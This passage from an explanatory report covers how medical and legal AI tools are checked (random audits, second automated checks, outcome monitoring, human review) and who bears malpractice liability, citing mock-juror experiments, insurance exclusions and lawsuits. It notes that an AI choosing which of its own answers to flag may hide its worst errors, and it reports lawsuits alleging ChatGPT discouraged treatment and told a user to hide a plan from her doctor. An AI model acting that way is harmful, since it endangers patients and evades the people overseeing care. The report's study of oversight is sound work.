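|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Common errors and gradual decline | Rare errors |
| A second automated check | Errors with a clear definition, such as a case that does not exist | Errors that both systems make |
| Outcome monitoring | A large or sudden rise in harm | Small or delayed harm, and most legal errors |
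| Human review of high-risk cases | Errors in the cases selected | Errors in cases that looked safe |

Random audits measure how good a tool is, but they do little to protect individual patients. If software makes ten dangerous errors in 10,000 renewals and physicians check a random 10%, there is a 35% chance that they will see none of them (0.9^10). When reviewers find no errors in *n* cases, the true error rate could plausibly still be as high as 3/*n*. After 250 clean cases, the size of Legion's first stage, the rate could still be 1.2%, or 120 errors in 10,000 renewals.

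An automated check is cheap enough to run on every case, but it needs to work differently from the AI it checks. Suppose an AI gets 1% of its answers wrong. If a checker's failures are unrelated to the AI's and it misses one error in ten, 0.1% of answers will contain an undetected error. If the checker is built on a similar model and misses six errors in ten, 0.6% will. Looking up a citation in a database is a stronger check than asking another LLM whether the legal argument is sound, because the lookup doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

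Outcome monitoring measures what patients care about most, but it is slow, and it takes much longer to detect a small decline than a disaster. Even the Kenyan trial was too small to confirm a modest benefit. Outcomes are harder to monitor in law because cases differ so much and a client may lose for reasons unrelated to the advice.

Reserving human review for high-risk cases gives reviewers more time for each one, but those cases are hard to choose. If the AI selects which of its own answers need review, it may fail to flag its most dangerous errors. Fixed rules avoid some of this problem. Legion's system must send a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, pregnancy or signs of mania, or if the patient asks for one. But the software still has to detect suicidal thoughts and mania from what the patient types.

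The FDA has begun to ask whether AI that acts on its own needs extra oversight because people have fewer chances to review its work, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). For prescription renewals, it would be sensible to send requests for risky drugs to a physician by fixed rule, run a separate drug-interaction checker on every request, audit a random sample of approvals, and track hospital admissions. Hospitals and law firms that keep routine sign-off could test it by adding known errors to a few drafts, counting how many the reviewers catch, and removing the rest before the drafts reach a patient or a court.

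## Who is responsible when AI-assisted advice is wrong?

A doctor or lawyer usually remains responsible for wrong advice even when AI helped to produce it, though an employer or software vendor may share the cost. The injured person has to prove that the professional fell below the standard of care, the level of skill and caution the law expects of a reasonable member of the profession. In experiments, mock jurors judged radiologists more harshly for missing something when AI had found it than when no AI was used. Courts have decided few malpractice cases involving AI, and the main suits against developers over medical and legal advice are recent.

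### What a patient or client must prove

A patient or client who sues for malpractice must prove that the professional owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them harm. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same requirements in the United States and Germany. Accepting a patient or client normally creates the duty, so most disputes are about the breach and what it caused. To decide whether there was a breach, the court asks what a reasonable colleague would have done with the same information, including the AI's output. A mistake by the AI therefore does not prove that the professional breached the duty.

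Two invented cases show how this works. In the first, a man arrives at hospital with signs of a stroke. A clot-dissolving drug could help him but would be dangerous if his brain is bleeding, so a radiologist checks a scan. In the second, the sales manager with the unpaid commission asks a lawyer how long she has to sue, and the correct answer is two years.

| What goes wrong | Radiologist | Lawyer | Main question about breach |
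|---|---|---|---|
| Follows wrong advice | The software finds no bleed, and she agrees | A research tool says three years, and he files too late | Would a reasonable colleague have spotted the error? |
| Rejects right advice | The software marks a bleed, and she dismisses it | The tool says two years, but he trusts his memory of three | Was there a good reason to disagree? |
| Doesn't use a tool that colleagues use | She misses a bleed the software would probably have marked | He misses a deadline the software would have flagged | Does ordinary care now include the tool? |
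| Lets AI text pass unread | She sees the bleed, but signs an AI-drafted report that says there is none | He knows the limit, but sends an AI-drafted email that says three years | Would reading the text have revealed the error? |

A lawyer who follows wrong AI advice has a weaker defence than a radiologist who does. The lawyer could have read the time limit in the statute, whereas a bleed can be so faint that careful radiologists miss it. Failing to read what the AI wrote is the hardest mistake to defend in either profession, because the professional already knew the right answer.

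Even a clear breach may not lead to compensation. If the bleed would have caused the same brain damage without the drug, the radiologist's mistake did not cause the damage. A patient who complains that the radiologist didn't use the software must show that it would have marked this bleed and that the mark would have changed his treatment. This may be hard to prove, since doctors in trials often rejected correct AI advice.

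Suppose a lawyer files a sales manager's claim for a $100,000 commission too late, and the claim had a 40% chance of winning. If she sues the lawyer, most US courts would award her nothing, because she has to prove that she would probably have won. An English court could award her about 40% of the claim for the lost chance, though English courts generally refuse to compensate patients this way for losing a 40% chance of recovery.

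### When not using AI becomes a breach

A radiologist who reads a scan without AI could probably defend that choice today, but the standard of care changes. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held a tugboat company liable for two barges lost in a storm. Its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most tug owners did not yet supply them. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but a court can decide that a whole trade's practice falls short of it.

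To argue that a doctor should have used AI, a patient's expert witness would need evidence about the particular tool and task, such as the Swedish trial in which radiologists with AI found more breast cancers. Wide use of AI in general would not be enough. Most doctors in the American Medical Association's 2026 survey used AI for something, but only 17% used it to help with diagnosis. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 accepts that lawyers may eventually need generative AI to do some tasks competently.

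The standard can also rise for professionals who already use AI. In 2023 a lawyer could plausibly say he did not know that ChatGPT invented cases. By 2026, Judge Aycock did not believe a lawyer who said she had never heard of hallucinated cases.

### Mock jurors and the missed bleed

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups, which received different information about AI. The table shows four of the results for the brain bleed case.

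| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and some scans it calls clear do contain a bleed (with the rate) | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

If the groups were about equal in size, each had about 260 people, so the gap between 56% and 50% could be due to chance. The rise to 72.9% is too large for that. In the chest case, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 78.7% of participants sided with the plaintiff when AI had found the cancer. Fewer ruled against the radiologist when they also learned how often the AI was wrong.

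The radiologist makes the same mistake in every version of the case. Jurors who know that software found the bleed probably think it was easier to see, and they aren't shown the other scans on which the software raised a false alarm. The software's error rates give them some of that context. But the share of false alerts varies between hospitals, so a vendor's general figure could also mislead a jury.

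Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a second experiment, published in March 2026, in which 282 people read about the brain bleed. In this invented case, a clot-dissolving drug made the bleeding worse (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). In every version, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist overruled it. Nearly 75% of participants found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before the warning.

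The experiment can't show whether participants valued the extra reading or the fact that the radiologist had formed an independent view first. It also tested only a case in which the AI was right. In that hypothetical case, the second reading did not help the patient because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, told AJMC (2026) that reading every scan twice would take longer but should reduce liability.

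### Accepting or rejecting treatment advice

Some legal scholars expected malpractice law to discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* summarises their reasoning. If an AI recommends a higher dose than normal, a doctor who fears a lawsuit may give the normal dose even when the AI is right.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this idea with 2,000 US adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Tacconelli and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. Each participant read about Ella, an invented patient with ovarian cancer, whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI about her chemotherapy. The researchers randomly varied whether the AI recommended the standard dose and whether the doctor accepted its advice. Ella came to harm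 in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | US adults | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejects, gives another dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose | Accepts | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose | Rejects, gives the standard dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

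(The article prints 6.07 as 60.07, but its other figures show what the number should be.)

In the US ratings, giving the standard dose added about 0.3 points and following the AI's advice added about 0.4. A doctor who rejected standard advice lost both, which explains the drop of 0.71. A doctor who rejected unusual advice lost the points for following the AI but gained those for giving the standard dose, so accepting and rejecting unusual advice scored about the same. The prediction that doctors would be safer refusing unusual advice therefore failed, although a small difference in either direction remains possible.

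The German doctors' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, whereas US juries choose between experts hired by each side. The doctors were more lenient than the public but still gave lower ratings to a colleague who rejected standard advice.

Participants rated reasonableness rather than deciding a verdict, and all of these averages are above the middle of the scale. They answered in 2023 and 2024 about a single cancer case. The researchers excluded nearly half of the American participants for not finishing or for failing attention checks.

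### Deciding whether to override a tool

A doctor who overrules AI seems to take a greater legal risk if the AI turns out to be right, especially when it recommended standard care. Always following the AI would do more to protect her from legal liability than to protect her patients from harm. Suppose software flags 100 brain scans as showing a bleed, but only 20 do. The radiologist correctly dismisses the 80 false alarms but also dismisses one real bleed. If that patient sues, the jury may never hear about the 80 scans on which the radiologist was right to overrule the software.

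If she acted on all 100 marks, she would avoid this lawsuit, but 80 people might have unnecessary tests and some stroke patients might wait longer for a drug they need. Bernstein told Bettelheim he was concerned about this kind of defensive medicine.

When a radiologist disagrees with an AI tool's warning, it makes sense for her to look at the scan again and record what she saw and why she rejected the warning. Mock jurors gave radiologists credit for a second reading, though neither of the two experiments tested the effect of a written explanation. Most malpractice cases settle before trial, so jurors' likely reactions matter mostly because they influence what settlement the two sides will accept.

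There seems to be no similar experiment on lawyers who overrule a research tool. Their disagreements with the tool may be easier to judge afterwards, because a court can read the statute or case itself.

### Employers and vendors

Employers are usually liable for their employees' negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Many US hospital doctors are independent contractors, so a patient suing the hospital may have to show that it presented the doctor as its own or was careless itself. A hospital might be careless if it installed software without testing it or ignored staff who reported errors.

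Law firms are also responsible for their lawyers' negligence. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, managing lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and other staff meet their professional duties. Formal Opinion 512 says managing lawyers should set clear AI policies and train people to follow them. A client may be able to use a lawyer's breach of an ethics rule as evidence of negligence, but the breach does not automatically entitle the client to damages.

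A patient can also sue the software's maker, arguing that the product was defective or lacked proper warnings. US courts have not settled when software counts as a product, and the maker may argue that it warned the doctor, who was supposed to judge the advice. Legal clients face another obstacle because product liability generally covers injury and damaged property but not purely financial loss, such as an unpaid commission.

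The European Union's new Product Liability Directive has the same gap. It covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This could help the stroke patient but not the sales manager.

Contracts can change who finally pays. Suppose a court awards the stroke patient $1 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the radiologist, 20% to the hospital and 30% to the vendor. If the hospital has agreed to cover the vendor's losses under an indemnity clause, it must repay the vendor's $300,000, so its cost rises from $200,000 to $500,000. The clause does not reduce the patient's claim, because he never signed the contract. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the American Medical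 Association's liability framework targets vendor indemnification clauses.

A law firm may be unable to pass the risk of an AI tool's errors to the tool's vendor or to its own clients. The vendor might limit its liability to the fees the firm paid, say $3,000. Under the model rules, the firm's lawyers can't limit their malpractice liability to a client in advance unless the client has independent legal advice. If the tool's error costs a client $200,000, the firm could owe the full amount and recover only $3,000 from the vendor.

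### What insurance covers

Malpractice insurance normally covers negligent advice, and a policy that doesn't mention AI probably still applies when software contributed to the mistake. Some insurers now want to exclude AI-related claims. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. These exclusions apply to general liability policies, which usually exclude professional services anyway.

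The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. If its policy had such an exclusion, the law firm in the example might have to pay the remaining $197,000 itself. The hospital could have a similar problem with its indemnity clause, since many policies exclude liability that the customer took on by contract.

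### Claims so far

Experts told Bettelheim that there are few established precedents on how AI might change malpractice liability in fields such as radiology. Most claims settle privately and others take years to reach judgment, so the shortage of precedents doesn't mean that few patients have complained. Courts have sanctioned many lawyers for invented citations, but no well-known judgment seems to have awarded a client damages for a lawyer's reliance on AI. Court fines don't compensate the client, who has to bring a separate claim.

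*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, a 2023 Alabama Supreme Court decision reproduced by Justia, is one of the closest medical cases, though the screening software involved may not count as AI. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic for heart tests after his father died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic sent his results to HeartWise, whose software used fixed protocols to label each one normal or abnormal. His heart ultrasound came back as normal. He died about two weeks after the clinic reviewed the report with him, and an autopsy found a congenital heart condition.

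His widow's negligence claim against HeartWise failed because she alleged that someone had misinterpreted the results, and interpreting them was not HeartWise's job. Her own expert blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through a programme built for people in their fifties. Her complaint did not allege that HeartWise designed the programme negligently, so a future patient could still try that argument.

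Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, says the developer, HeartWise, escaped liability because its licence left final decisions to doctors. Bettelheim leaves out the widow's fraud claim, which the court allowed her to pursue against HeartWise over what it had told the public about its programme. The court also sent her negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors back to the lower court.

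In law, DoNotPay advertised its online service as a "robot lawyer", but the US Federal Trade Commission said the company had never tested whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. Under an order finalised in 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000 and had to stop making such claims without evidence.

People have also begun to sue OpenAI over advice from ChatGPT. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued the company in San Francisco on 22 July 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs, and that it practised medicine without a licence. OpenAI says the chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals.

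In another suit, the parents of a 31-year-old software engineer from Seattle allege that she died after following ChatGPT's plan for stopping her epilepsy medicine. They also allege that it told her to hide the plan from her doctor and to keep following it despite seizures (גואטה, 2026, *אל תספרי לרופא*, "Don't tell the doctor"). OpenAI responded that newer versions are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention. Both suits were at the complaint stage when these reports appeared, in July and November.

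In March 2026 the US arm of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled with the company. OpenAI said the complaint had no merit.

These users got their advice directly from ChatGPT, so OpenAI can't argue that a doctor or lawyer should have caught the error. Causation is still hard to prove. Winters, for example, would have to show that he would have sought treatment sooner without the chatbot's advice.

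### Should professionals bear the risk of tools they cannot inspect?

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that it also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the association wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors.

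The argument for this change is that liability should fall on those who can prevent the mistake. A radiologist can't retrain the software, test it on 10,000 scans or find out that an update made it worse. The association's example is a plausible recommendation, based on incomplete laboratory results, that a doctor may have no way to verify. If doctors pay for errors they couldn't have found, the vendor has less reason to fix them. Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim argue that people shift too much blame onto doctors because doctors appear to control the technology.

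Defenders of the present rule can answer that negligence law already protects a doctor who could not reasonably have caught the error. Doctors rely on laboratory machines they can't inspect, and courts ask whether the doctor used the results carefully. The doctor may also be the only person who knows both the patient and what the AI advised. Complete immunity would give her less reason to check the advice, and would leave the patient to sue a vendor over a defect in software the patient can't inspect either.

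The effect of the liability shield depends on whether using a tool "as intended" includes properly checking its output. If it does, the shield would mainly protect careful doctors from jurors' hindsight. If it doesn't, a doctor could sign an unread report and still be protected. The case for shifting liability to the hospital is strongest when it requires a tool and leaves doctors no time to check the output, because the hospital controls both conditions.

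Lawyers have a weaker claim to such protection when they use research tools, since they can read the cited cases. Their position in document review is closer to the radiologist's, because they can't easily tell which emails a tool missed.
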